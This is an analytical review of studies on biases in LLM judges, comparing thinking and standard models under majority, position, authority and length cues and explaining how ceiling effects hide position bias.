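| Judge | Emerton | Orca | Py | Truthy | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 → 25 | 78 → 42 | 75 → 45 | 62 → 43 | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (thinking) | 73 → 37 | 71 → 54 | 74 → 58 | 63 → 50 | 20.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75 → 19 | 67 → 35 | 85 → 55 | 68 → 40 | 36.5 |
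| R1-distilled 70B (thinking) | 73 → 29 | 70 → 35 | 65 → 53 | 62 → 42 | 27.8 |
| GPT-4o | 76 → 65 | 72 → 65 | 79 → 72 | 65 → 61 | 7.3 |

The paper concludes from R1's losses that reasoning models "tend to be more vulnerable" to majority claims and are no more robust than standard models. But in the paper's own matched pairs, the thinking model fell less than its partner in seven of eight comparisons, the exception being the 70B pair on Orca-DPO. A nine-point difference on 100 items could easily be chance, but the pattern across the eight comparisons is harder to dismiss as chance.

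The apparent contradiction comes from GPT-4o, a standard model that was by far the most robust judge. With GPT-4o included, the three standard judges fell by 25 points on average, almost the same as the 24 points for the two thinking judges. But the study has no thinking counterpart to GPT-4o, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. R1 still lost about half its accuracy on Emerton-DPO, so thinking didn't protect it from bias.

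The prompt probably widened the gap within each pair. In the published example, the prompt allowed only a letter as the response, so the standard judges could not write out any analysis. R1's advantage over V3 might have been smaller if V3 had written even a short explanation.

The results on the exam questions are less clear. On maths, the majority claim lowered R1's accuracy from 92% to 82% and V3's only from 56% to 54%, yet R1 kept more of its original verdicts (82% against 76%). R1's accuracy fell further because it started with more correct answers. The distilled 70B model kept fewer verdicts than Llama 3.3 on both maths (48% against 64%) and chemistry (47% against 55%). Guessing may explain much of this, since a judge that doesn't know the answer to a ten-option question will often change its choice on a rerun even without a cue. Even R1's accuracy on the chemistry questions before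 any cue ranges from 76% to 95% across the paper's tables, so small differences on these questions mean little.

Wang and colleagues also read the reasoning traces. In one example, R1 first writes that two answers contain the same facts, then treats the 90% figure as a hint that it has missed something, and finally judges that the popular answer gives more context. Wang and colleagues say the model rebuilt its criteria to fit the majority. That reading is plausible, but using popularity as weak evidence isn't obviously a mistake when the answers are almost equal and the judge hasn't been told to ignore it. A trace may also omit what influenced the verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025), which tested cues about who wrote an answer and when, found that judges' explanations often failed to mention the cues behind their verdicts.

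### Later answers and "wait, let me think"

For position bias, Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on the preference pairs with the better answer first ($a_1$) and with it second ($a_2$). The lean toward the second slot is then

$$P(\text{second}) - 0.5 = \frac{a_2 - a_1}{2}.$$

V3, the standard model, favours later answers much more strongly than R1, the thinking model, does, although the paper describes this preference as a consistent trait of reasoning models. On Emerton-DPO, R1 was right 60% of the time when the better answer came first and 85% when it came second, a lean of 0.125. V3 scored 39% and 93%, a lean of 0.27. Averaged over the four preference sets, the lean was about 0.06 for R1 and 0.17 for V3.

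The 70B pair suggests that the direction of the lean comes from DeepSeek's training data. On Emerton-DPO, Llama 3.3 leaned toward the first answer by 0.125, while the version trained on R1's outputs leaned toward the second by 0.055. V3's preference doesn't hold for every format. On ten-option chemistry questions, V3 was right 57% of the time when the correct option came first and 37% when it came last, while R1 scored 92% and 91%.

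Wang and colleagues propose that a "superficial reflection bias" explains the preference for later answers. Reasoning examples in the training data start with working and end with a conclusion, so a model trained on them may treat the first answer as working and the second as the conclusion. The researchers tested this by inserting "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers. This shifted the DeepSeek models' verdicts toward the later answer, even though the phrase gives no information about either one.

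V3 showed the effect too, so it isn't specific to thinking models. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on a wider range of judges, always placing the better answer first. With the phrase present, 11.4% of R1's correct verdicts became wrong, compared with 8.7% for Kimi-K2-Instruct, a large standard model, and 33.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small one. Some of these verdicts would have changed on a rerun without the phrase. Still, it seems the phrase can mislead many judges, especially weak ones.

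Distraction follows the same pattern as position within the DeepSeek pair. On Emerton-DPO, V3 scored 40% when the irrelevant sentence was about the right answer and 90% when it was about the wrong one, so it was avoiding whichever answer the sentence mentioned. R1's scores were 56% and 82%. In the 70B pair, Llama 3.3 scored 60% and 87%, and the distilled model 74% and 71%. (The paper's text gives R1's loss on this dataset as 18 points, but its table shows 12.)

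### Twelve biases on one benchmark

Zhou and colleagues built JudgeBiasBench to compare judges on twelve biases. They started with human-labelled pairs of answers from the HelpSteer3 dataset. For seven biases of style and content, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers, adding the misleading feature to the worse one and removing it from the better one. A stronger Gemini model then checked that the better answer was still better. This left 4,504 items. Two human annotators checked 100 of the rewritten pairs and judged that the better answer was still better in 97 of them.

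The table gives the BSR in percent for six of the judges. "Concreteness" means adding specific-looking numbers and technical terms.

| Judge | Position | Majority | Length | Concreteness | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.6 | 19.5 | 11.2 | 1.7 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.9 | 15.1 | 22.5 | 10.0 | 11.8 |
| o4-mini | 9.1 | 8.8 | 30.5 | 5.6 | 12.3 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 25.4 | 22.6 | 13.0 | 1.4 | 12.4 |
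| Qwen3-8B | 45.8 | 21.7 | 41.2 | 12.5 | 22.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.8 | 43.6 | 66.0 | 45.5 | 35.2 |

Zhou and colleagues count the top three as reasoning models and conclude that strong reasoning helps reduce bias. However, the benchmark has no matched pairs of reasoning and standard models, and most of the standard judges are much smaller or older. Kimi-K2, the one large and recent standard model, performs almost the same as o4-mini. The paper also doesn't state whether the hybrid models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-8B, had thinking switched on.

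Kimi-K2's average depends heavily on position bias. Excluding that bias lowers the average to 10.8, below R1 (12.3) and o4-mini (12.7). The position test also favours R1. It moves the better answer from first place to second and counts the verdicts that become wrong, so it detects a preference for the first answer. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, R1 tended to prefer the second answer, which would make it look robust here.

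Counting verdict changes in both directions also alters the ranking. If a judge's verdicts varied only at random, about as many would change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. For R1, 444 verdicts became wrong and 222 became right, a net loss of 4.9 points of accuracy. For Kimi-K2, the standard judge, the counts were 437 and 340, a net loss of 2.2 points. On this measure Kimi-K2 was less biased than R1 and o4-mini, and its BSR was high partly because it was inconsistent.

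The results for each bias are more informative than the average. All three reasoning judges lost fewer correct verdicts than Kimi-K2 to position and to majority claims. However, R1 and o4-mini lost far more to length, and all three lost at least slightly more to concreteness.

### Length, detail and polish

Huang and colleagues found the same weakness in their four matched pairs. They used BiasBench, a set of 80 handcrafted pairs of answers in which the worse answer has a tempting feature, and LLMBar, the instruction-following test. The table gives accuracy in percent.

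| Pair (standard / thinking) | BiasBench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 81.3 / 65.0 | 76.5 / 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 82.5 / 67.5 | 67.7 / 79.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, Instruct / Thinking | 81.3 / 77.5 | 59.3 / 83.1 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, Instruct / Thinking | 80.0 / 75.0 | 64.6 / 77.6 |

All four thinking judges did worse on BiasBench and better on LLMBar. R1 got 13 fewer BiasBench items right than V3. It got five fewer right on length, three fewer on concreteness and five fewer on continuation, where the worse answer continues the text in the prompt instead of following the instruction. The two models scored the same in the other three categories.

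The benchmark is very small, however, and the two newer Qwen3 pairs differ by only three and four items, too few to establish that thinking did any harm. The large gaps are in the two older pairs, whose models differ more in their training. BiasBench also measures accuracy on tempting items without a neutral version for comparison, so it can't fully separate bias from error. Zhou and colleagues make this criticism of its "familiar knowledge" category, where a judge may fail simply because it misunderstands an idiom.

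Huang and colleagues suggest that thinking judges go through a list of qualities and score each answer on them. A long answer full of specifics then gets credit for depth and detail, even if it is worse overall. On LLMBar, by contrast, the judge can check each answer against the instruction and find that one did the wrong task. Being able to check answers would also explain why thinking helped Qwen3 4B against padding in the tests by Jayarao and colleagues. They padded only answers that were verifiably wrong, and a judge that does the arithmetic can find a mistake in it however long the answer is.

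### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from which standard judge the thinking model is compared with. R1 looks easily swayed by a majority compared with GPT-4o, but fairly robust compared with V3. Almost any recent model looks unbiased compared with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The rest depends largely on the kind of cue. A majority claim and the order of the answers are separate from the answers' content, so a judge that spends its reasoning on the content is less likely to rely on them. Length, detail and tone are part of the answer, and judges often have instructions to reward similar qualities. The prompt that Lukassen and colleagues took from CALM, an earlier benchmark of judge biases, includes instructions to consider depth and level of detail, and later to ignore length. More reasoning doesn't establish where useful detail becomes padding.

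Newer standard judges show the same division. Lukassen and colleagues tested seven language models on preference pairs from a collection that includes all four datasets used by Wang and colleagues. Swapping the answers gave an excess of 37 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B, all with reasoning off, the excess was between 3 and 6 points for both swapped answers and majority claims. These judges wrote only a short explanation before the verdict. Judges therefore no longer need extended thinking to avoid most position and majority bias.

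Surface features still had large effects. In a separate set of maths and science answers, rewriting one answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone gave an excess of 29 to 38 points for all five 2026 judges. These included GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose reasoning can't be turned off and was set to low effort. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, which would justify some of the changed verdicts.

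Length bias has also changed direction, as the 2026 judges now penalise padding. Padding the worse answer barely affected them, while padding the better one gave an excess of 10 to 19 points, so a test that pads only the worse answer would miss this bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that verbosity bias varied by model family, so a correction that works for one company's judge may not work for another's.

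### Reducing the bias that remains

Wang and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt: warnings about specific biases, a general request to reflect on whether the judgment is biased, and five worked examples of resisting a bias. With the false majority on Truthy-DPO, the five judges averaged 47%. This rose to 66% with the warnings, 57% with the request to reflect, and 74% with the examples. None of the three reduced position bias much, but an evaluator can handle that more directly by presenting the answers in both orders.

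The gain from the examples is suspicious, because the same judges averaged only 64% with no majority claim. The majority is wrong in the published example and in every test item, so a judge could learn to pick the answer the majority supposedly rejects. With two answers to choose from, this strategy would always be correct on the test, but it would fail whenever the majority was right.

Training can have the same side effect. Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B to reason about its verdicts. Training on ordinary preference pairs lowered its BSR from 26.9% to 20.7%, and adding pairs in which the worse answer had a misleading feature lowered it to 10.8%. But the judge trained with the added pairs scored 77.4% on items with an injected misleading feature and only 72.1% on the originals, so it had probably learned to treat the feature as a sign of the worse answer.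 Putting the feature on the better answer would test this.

Huang and colleagues proposed PlanJudge, in which the judge gets an evaluation plan and then follows it step by step. People can write the plan for a type of task, the model can write it after reading the question, or the two approaches can be combined. The table gives accuracy on BiasBench in percent.

| Judge | No plan | Handwritten | Self-written | Combined |
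|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.3 | 92.1 | 81.3 | 98.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.0 | 75.0 | 81.3 | 97.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.5 | 87.5 | 75.0 | 93.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 67.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 95.0 |

The combined plans nearly eliminated the errors, but people who knew the benchmark contributed to them. The published handwritten plans, which are for RewardBench, describe the typical worse answer in each category, such as a brief one in Chat. An evaluator facing a new task would not have that information.

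The self-written plans are a fairer test, although that prompt also names the type of task. They improved both thinking judges by about 16 points, to the level V3 and Qwen2.5 reached without a plan. They had no effect on V3 and made Qwen2.5 worse. This would make sense if the thinking judges had been giving credit for every quality they could list, because writing a plan means deciding beforehand which qualities matter.

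## Why can an easy benchmark make a reasoning model look unbiased?

A position bias can change a verdict only when the judge finds the two answers close. A capable judge rarely finds them close on an easy benchmark, so its measured bias can fall almost to zero while its preference for one slot is unchanged. This is a ceiling effect, because when nearly every verdict is right, few can depend on the order of the answers. Thinking judges are usually more accurate than standard ones, so they are closer to the ceiling on the same items, and their low bias scores are harder to interpret.

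### The same bias at four levels of difficulty

A simple model using log-odds gives a sense of the size of the effect. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so log-odds of 0 correspond to 50%, 1 to 73%, 2 to 88% and 4 to 98%. The logistic function $s(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ converts log-odds back into a probability.

Let $d$ be the quality gap between the two answers as the judge perceives it, and $b$ the judge's position bias, both in log-odds. The bias helps the better answer in the favoured slot and hurts it in the other slot:

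$$P(\text{better answer wins}) = \begin{cases} s(d+b) & \text{in the favoured slot} \\ s(d-b) & \text{in the other slot.} \end{cases}$$

An evaluator can't observe $b$ directly, only the difference between these two probabilities. The table keeps $b$ at 0.5 and changes only $d$. (At $d = 0$ neither answer is better, so the row applies to either one.)

| Quality gap $d$ | Wins in favoured slot | Wins in other slot | Visible difference | Items per order to detect it |
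|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 24.5 points | about 60 |
| 1 | 81.8% | 62.2% | 19.5 points | about 80 |
| 2 | 92.4% | 81.8% | 10.7 points | about 150 |
| 4 | 98.9% | 97.1% | 1.8 points | about 920 |

The bias $b$ is the same in every row, but the visible difference at $d = 4$ is less than a tenth of that at $d = 0$. When every pair appears in both orders, the position lean is half the visible difference, so the same judge would have a lean of 0.122 on the hardest items and 0.009 on the easiest. Norman and colleagues found that reasoning and frontier models had systematically lower position bias than small, cheap ones. We would also expect that result if all the judges had the same $b$ and the stronger ones had a larger $d$.

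For a small bias $b$, the visible difference is roughly $2b\,p(1-p)$, where $p = s(d)$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the judge is undecided ($d = 0$) and 0.018 at $d = 4$. It is also 0.018 at $d = -4$, where the judge is confidently wrong, so a bias is as hard to see in confident mistakes as in confident correct verdicts.

The ceiling doesn't depend on the logistic curve. Ok, Park and Lee (2026) point out in *One Bias Score, Two Factors* that if a model's answer to a question changes with the order of the options, it must be wrong in at least one ordering. With $K$ options and accuracy $A$ over $K$ rotations of the options, the share of questions that flip is therefore at most $K(1-A)$. If a judge compares two answers with 98% accuracy, at most 4% of its verdicts can flip, however biased it is.

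They also tested 41 open models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and found that flips clustered on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities. The gap between those probabilities separated flipping questions from stable ones with a median AUC of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino likewise found little position bias when uncertainty was low (*Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*).

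### What it costs to find a hidden bias

The last column of the table gives the number of independent items per order that a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two win rates, the standard approximation is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

As accuracy rises, verdicts vary less, which makes the bias slightly easier to detect, but the difference between orders shrinks much faster. A study with 200 items per order would very probably find the bias at $d = 2$ and very probably miss it at $d = 4$.

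A real benchmark mixes easy and hard items. Suppose 90% of the items have $d = 4$ and 10% have $d = 0$. The visible difference is 4.1 points, and the hard items account for 60% of it. Two benchmarks could therefore give the same judge very different bias scores only because one has a larger share of hard items.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports a null result near the ceiling. It tested language models on questions from the US law school admission test, with the answer choices in their original order and in a shuffled one. On 77 questions from one official test, GPT-5 scored 98.7% with the original order and 97.4% with the shuffled one, a difference of one question, and the paper acknowledges that the sample is small. On 1,037 further questions, the scores of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the two orders were equivalent to within 2 points. This does not rule out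 a bias of 0.5, which moves accuracy by less than 2 points at $d = 4$ in the two-answer model above.

Comparing original and shuffled scores is also a weak test because it can miss a letter preference. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters in both versions, a preference for A should help and hurt as often in one version as in the other, and the total score won't change. Small models changed 25–30% of their answers, with gains and losses balancing out. The paper took this as a sign of randomness, but a fixed letter preference would balance out too. How often the models chose each letter is better evidence, and those counts didn't differ significantly from an even spread.

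A null result is easier to judge when a study reports the smallest effect it could have detected. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of biases that models fail to mention, reports this threshold at 80% power. The smallest effects it found were 1.5 to 2.2 points, in experiments with larger samples or less stringent statistical corrections.

### The detection band

Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, looked for the range of accuracy where position bias can be detected on multiple-choice tests. Tamba ran GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 on five subjects from MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark with four options per question. Each model answered every question in all 24 possible option orders, at temperature 0. The 24,000 total calls work out to 50 questions per subject for each model, if the split was even. Tamba registered predictions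 before seeing half of the data.

A chi-squared test then checked whether the results differed from those expected of a model without position bias. It detected position bias only where a model's base accuracy was roughly between 60% and 95%. Tamba adds that every frontier-tier model scores above this range on standard MMLU, and that the absence of a signal there means "not measurable, not unbiased". Most of the four models tested were small or inexpensive, so the claim about frontier models seems to rest on their MMLU scores. Tamba presents the study as a complement to a June 2026 paper on the ceiling effect, and says that together they identify where position bias can be measured.

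The 95% edge depends partly on sample size. In the table above, a study with 1,000 items per order would usually detect the bias even at 98% accuracy. A larger bias would also be detectable at accuracies closer to 100%. The band is therefore a useful warning about tests of similar size, but it isn't a fixed property of language models.

A study can also find no bias for reasons other than an easy benchmark. Ok and colleagues gave three OpenAI models 535 MMLU questions, rotating the options, and detected no significant lean toward any letter. One model, GPT-6 Luna, changed its answer at least once on 34% of the questions. By the limit of $K(1-A)$, its accuracy was at most about 91%, so it wasn't above Tamba's band. Luna gave a different answer 17% of the time when the identical prompt was repeated and 21% of the time when the options moved, so most of its instability was random variation,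 which has no consistent direction. The test for a lean was also deliberately conservative, so it could have missed a small one.

### Why very hard items don't work either

In the logistic model, harder items are always better for detection, since the visible difference is largest at $d = 0$. Tamba's band still has a lower limit, because below about 60% accuracy an effect that Tamba calls processing load outweighs any signal specific to the subject. In weaker models, this effect appears as a steady decline from option A to option D.

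Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, show what can happen when a model's accuracy is close to chance. They rounded the weights of two small Qwen3 models to fewer bits, which saves memory but damages the model, and tested them on four multiple-choice benchmarks. At full precision, the 0.6B model was 49% accurate, already below Tamba's band. With 3-bit weights, it was 25.4% accurate, about the same as guessing. When the answer options were shown in two different orders, it gave different answers 75% of the time, as two random guesses would. It put only 35% of its next-token probability on the letters A to D.

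The damaged model still strongly favored certain slots. Khan and colleagues measure this as slot skew, which is 0 for an even spread over four options and 0.75 for a model that always picks the same letter. The 3-bit model had a skew of 0.62. When they replaced the rounding errors with random noise of the same size, accuracy was again at chance, but the skew was 0.45 with one draw of noise and 0.24 with another. These scores reflect how a particular copy was damaged more than a bias one would expect to find in a working judge. When accuracy is at chance, a bias may therefore be easy to detect but of very little use to an evaluator.

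### Did reasoning lower the bias or widen the gap?

Suppose a standard judge shows a visible difference of 19.5 points and its thinking counterpart shows 4.7. Reasoning may have lowered $b$, making the judge less inclined to favour a slot, or it may have raised $d$, making the better answer so clear that the inclination seldom matters.

| Judge | $d$ | $b$ | Accuracy | Visible difference | Same judge on equal answers |
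|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 0.5 | 72% | 19.5 points | 24.5 points |
| Thinking, wider gap | 3 | 0.5 | 95% | 4.7 points | 24.5 points |
| Thinking, lower bias | 1 | 0.12 | 73% | 4.7 points | 6.0 points |

Both thinking judges are improvements on these items. But a developer who uses the one with the wider gap to compare two nearly equal versions of a chatbot will see the full bias again. Many published results are consistent with either case. For example, *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) places the correct MMLU answer at one fixed letter at a time and finds less position bias in larger models and with step-by-step prompting, both of which also usually raise accuracy.

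Candidates of equal quality separate the explanations most directly, because at $d = 0$ there is no better answer for a more accurate judge to spot. Several tests come close to this. *ABCD* (2026) uses NonsenseQA, a set of questions with no meaningful right answer, and Jeong and colleagues (2025) estimate a model's position preference from prompts without content. But a model may treat nonsense differently from real answers, so near-identical real answers are a more realistic test. @LechMazur (2026) had judges compare two lightly edited versions of the same story. The median model reversed its choice in 45% of the decisive cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 66%.

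Random indecision can't explain a reversal rate above 50%. If a judge picks a given answer with probability $p$ regardless of the order, two independent verdicts disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument for a panel of four open model families, which reversed 55.4% of their verdicts overall. If the two answers are equally good, the logistic model gives a reversal rate of $s(b)^2 + (1-s(b))^2$, so a rate of 66% would correspond to a bias $b$ of about 1.3. That is much larger than the bias in the tables above, though the judge may not see two edited stories as exactly equal.

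**Comparison at equal accuracy** is the other way to separate the explanations. If a thinking judge and a standard judge are equally accurate on a set of items but the thinking judge leans less, a wider gap is an unlikely reason. When the accuracies differ, the two win rates give a rough estimate of both quantities:

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln\tfrac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\tfrac{p_2}{1-p_2}\right], \qquad d = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln\tfrac{p_1}{1-p_1} + \ln\tfrac{p_2}{1-p_2}\right].$$

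On Emerton-DPO, DeepSeek-V3's win rates of 93% and 39% give $b \approx 1.5$ and $d \approx 1.1$, while DeepSeek-R1's 85% and 60% give $b \approx 0.7$ and the same $d$. R1 seems to have been less biased on this dataset but no better at identifying the better answer. However, the estimate uses only 100 items, and R1's extra training may explain the difference.

In the Qwen3 4B results from Jayarao and colleagues, the standard judge was 77.1% accurate on Reasoning pairs, so at most 46% of pairs could flip, and about 24% did. With thinking on, it was 96.1% accurate, so at most 8% could flip, and about 4% did. The flip rate was roughly half its maximum in both modes. Thinking apparently reduced errors of every kind, with no special effect on those that depended on order.

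That caution applies to pairwise tests in general. Ok and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.74 between accuracy and flip rate on two-option benchmarks, very close to the −0.76 that the cap on flips alone would produce. On four-option benchmarks with accuracy of at most 75%, where the cap has no effect, the correlation was still −0.88, so accuracy and stability are related for other reasons too.

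*A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) compares other ways of posing multiple-choice questions with simply asking for the answer, and finds that order sensitivity can improve without a gain in accuracy. Khan and colleagues give an example in the opposite direction. When they quantized the 0.6B model to 4 bits, its flip rate rose from 42% to 64%, but this was still 5 points below what independent random errors would produce at the same accuracy. Its slot skew was 0.53, far above the 0.06 expected from such errors, so comparing flip rates alone would have missed the model's stronger lean toward certain slots.

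Answer quality can also distort measurements of other biases. Awuni and colleagues measured whether judges favour answers from their own model family. A common statistic, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, made Qwen look strongly biased (0.160) and Yi almost unbiased (−0.004). But Qwen also wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, and the statistic had a correlation of 0.95 with answer quality across the four families. When the researchers instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi both scored 0.076.

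### Where the simple model fails

The model treats $b$ as a constant, but a judge's bias can vary with the question and the format. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) had one judge compare statements from political science studies in both orders. Its choice changed with the order for 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another, but it leaned toward whichever statement came second in the first study and barely leaned either way in the other. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) found that judges also favour certain positions in a list of possible scores. For most of the judges tested, this bias was weakest with three or five scores to choose from and stronger with two or nine. An estimate of $b$ from equal answers in one format may therefore be wrong for another.

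Converting pooled win rates into log-odds doesn't fully undo the ceiling effect either. In the earlier benchmark with 90% easy items and 10% hard ones, the formula gives a $b$ of 0.33, although the true value is 0.5 on every item. The DeepSeek estimates have the same weakness. If more of the items were very easy for R1, or if it confidently misjudged more of them, its bias would look smaller than it was.

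The assumption that the bias simply adds to the quality gap is also doubtful. *Tampered ML* (2026) had models choose between an original machine-learning research proposal and a copy with a flaw inserted. Models often picked the original in one order and the flawed copy in the other. When Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in only one order, it had identified the flaw 92% of the time, which suggests that most of these correct choices were not luck. The order seems to have affected whether the model noticed the flaw, and so changed $d$ itself.

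Several models also reported less confidence and wrote longer reasoning when the original proposal came second, even if their verdict was correct. An evaluator who records confidence as well as the verdict may therefore find an effect of order on items where the verdict never changes.

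## What appears when the items are made harder?

A thinking judge and its standard counterpart can look equally consistent on easy pairs even when the thinking judge is much more consistent on harder ones, especially when it can check the answers. Harder sets also reveal problems that thinking doesn't solve. On history questions, for example, an invented citation lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy about as much as DeepSeek-V3's.

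### Four kinds of hard item

An item can be hard for at least four reasons, which affect the measurements differently.

| Kind of hardness | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Small quality gap | Two decent answers from the same model | A bias has more influence on the verdict |
| Difficult content | Two olympiad solutions, one with a subtle error | The gap is small for a judge that can't solve the problem and large for one that can |
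| Misleading cue | A wrong answer with an invented citation | The cue pulls the verdict toward the wrong answer |
| Doubtful label | Two essays on which human raters disagree | A sound verdict can count as an error |

In the logistic model above, a small quality gap lowers $d$ for every judge, while difficult content lowers it only for judges that can't work out the answer. A misleading cue acts like a bias $b$ that always favours the worse answer. A doubtful label changes neither $d$ nor $b$ but distorts the score. The clearest way thinking could help is by raising $d$ on difficult content.

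### Closer pairs

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* isolates the quality gap between answers well, because its easy and hard sets use the same 650 questions and differ only in the answers. In the easy set, six models of very different ability, from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to Llama 3.2 1B, each answered every question. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers to each question. Thirteen judges then compared every pair of answers in both orders.

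The judges were roughly three times as inconsistent on the hard set. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to keep a stable preference in nearly a quarter of the hard cases. This measure reflects more than position bias, because it includes random variation and counts a judge as inconsistent for picking a winner in one order and a tie in the other. People also found the close pairs harder, taking 10.4 minutes per comparison instead of 7.3.

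*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reports a similar result using an outside measure of the gap between items. Six models judged which of two medical exam questions was harder. They were generally more accurate when the questions' measured difficulty differed more, though the smaller models' results fluctuated more.

The judge's own uncertainty also predicts how much a bias will matter. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked 12 models yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals. The models saw each question alone, or after 5 to 50 earlier ones with mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. When a model had wavered on a question asked alone, the history shifted its answers by 0.36 standard deviations. When it had always given the same answer, the shift was only 0.15. Temkit had also labelled some questions as ambiguous in advance, but those labels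 added little once the model's own uncertainty was known. (The paper describes a shift toward the earlier answers, but its negative scores mean a shift away under its own formula, so only the sizes are safe to use.)

### Thinking on and off, by category

None of those three comparisons isolates the effect of thinking. The best evidence on that effect is the swap test that Jayarao and colleagues ran on Qwen3 4B, broken down by RewardBench category. Their figures also imply how often the judge was wrong in both orders. When a verdict flips, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so with accuracy $A$ and flip rate $f$, the share wrong in both orders is $1 - A - f/2$. The table gives percentages with thinking off and on.

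| Category | Swap consistency (off / on) | Wrong in both orders (off / on) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.3 / 95.3 | 2.5 / 1.5 |
| Safety | 88.9 / 93.4 | 10.3 / 9.0 |
| Chat Hard | 72.8 / 80.0 | 26.3 / 11.2 |
| Reasoning | 76.4 / 96.4 | 11.2 / 2.1 |

On Reasoning pairs, thinking raised consistency by 20 points and removed most of the stable mistakes. A test that used only Chat pairs would have shown no gain in consistency.

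The results on Chat Hard are more mixed. Thinking removed over half of the stable mistakes, but the verdict still flipped with the order on one pair in five. At 79% accuracy, at most 42% of pairs can flip, so the thinking judge had almost half of the flips possible. The standard judge flipped on 27% of pairs out of a possible 80%, or about a third. Thinking made the judge right more often on these pairs, but there is little sign that it made the remaining errors less dependent on order.

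The two modes also got different items right. On Chat Hard, only the thinking judge was right in 22.5% of cases and only the standard judge in 4.0%. On Reasoning, the shares were 16.6% and 1.7%. On Chat, they were 2.7% and 1.8%, so the losses cancelled most of the gains. A smaller test in 23 languages showed the same pattern. Thinking added 20 points of accuracy on Reasoning, 11 on Chat Hard and none on Chat.

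Misleading cues also changed more verdicts on Chat Hard than on Reasoning. When the researchers padded the worse answer, the thinking judge kept 71.9% of its verdicts on Chat Hard and 95.1% on Reasoning, while the standard judge kept 59.5% and 88.3%.

Thinking slightly lowered consistency on Chat Hard when the prompt named an answer's author, from 85.7% to 83.7%. It raised consistency from 84.1% to 89.1% when the prompt contained an irrelevant note, so the drop probably doesn't reflect a general loss of consistency. Perhaps a name such as "Human Expert" influenced the thinking judge's choice when the answers themselves didn't settle it. But if the sample of 1,000 pairs had the same mix as the whole benchmark, only about 150 came from Chat Hard, and a two-point drop would be about three pairs.

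### A fake authority in four subjects

In their authority test, which works as a natural experiment, Wang and colleagues attached the same kind of false endorsement to wrong options in four subjects. Before this cue, R1's lead over V3 ranged from 40 points in chemistry to 2 in history. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after the cue.

| Judge | Maths | Chemistry | History | Psychology |
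|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60 → 33 | 51 → 20 | 67 → 49 | 78 → 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (thinking) | 94 → 91 | 91 → 78 | 69 → 52 | 82 → 70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41 → 29 | 40 → 20 | 69 → 52 | 76 → 70 |
| R1-distilled 70B (thinking) | 57 → 38 | 40 → 38 | 61 → 29 | 71 → 45 |

R1's accuracy barely changed in maths, while V3 lost almost half of its accuracy. In history and psychology, where the two models started at similar levels, they lost nearly the same amount. R1 can detect a cited expert's error in a maths problem by calculating the answer, but more reasoning may not help it detect an error about a historical fact it can't recall.

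A ceiling effect explains some of R1's advantage in maths, but probably not all of it. V3's score in maths fell by about 1.1 in log-odds. The same fall would have taken R1 from 94% to about 84%, but it fell only to 91%. In chemistry, a fall equal to V3's in log-odds would have taken R1 to 71%, but it fell only to 78%. In history and psychology, the two models' scores fell by almost the same amount in log-odds. With 100 questions per subject, these differences are suggestive at best.

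Wang and colleagues also describe a chemistry question on which R1 first reached the right answer and then abandoned it because of the citation. A judge that can solve a problem can therefore still be misled unless it also favors its own solution over the source.

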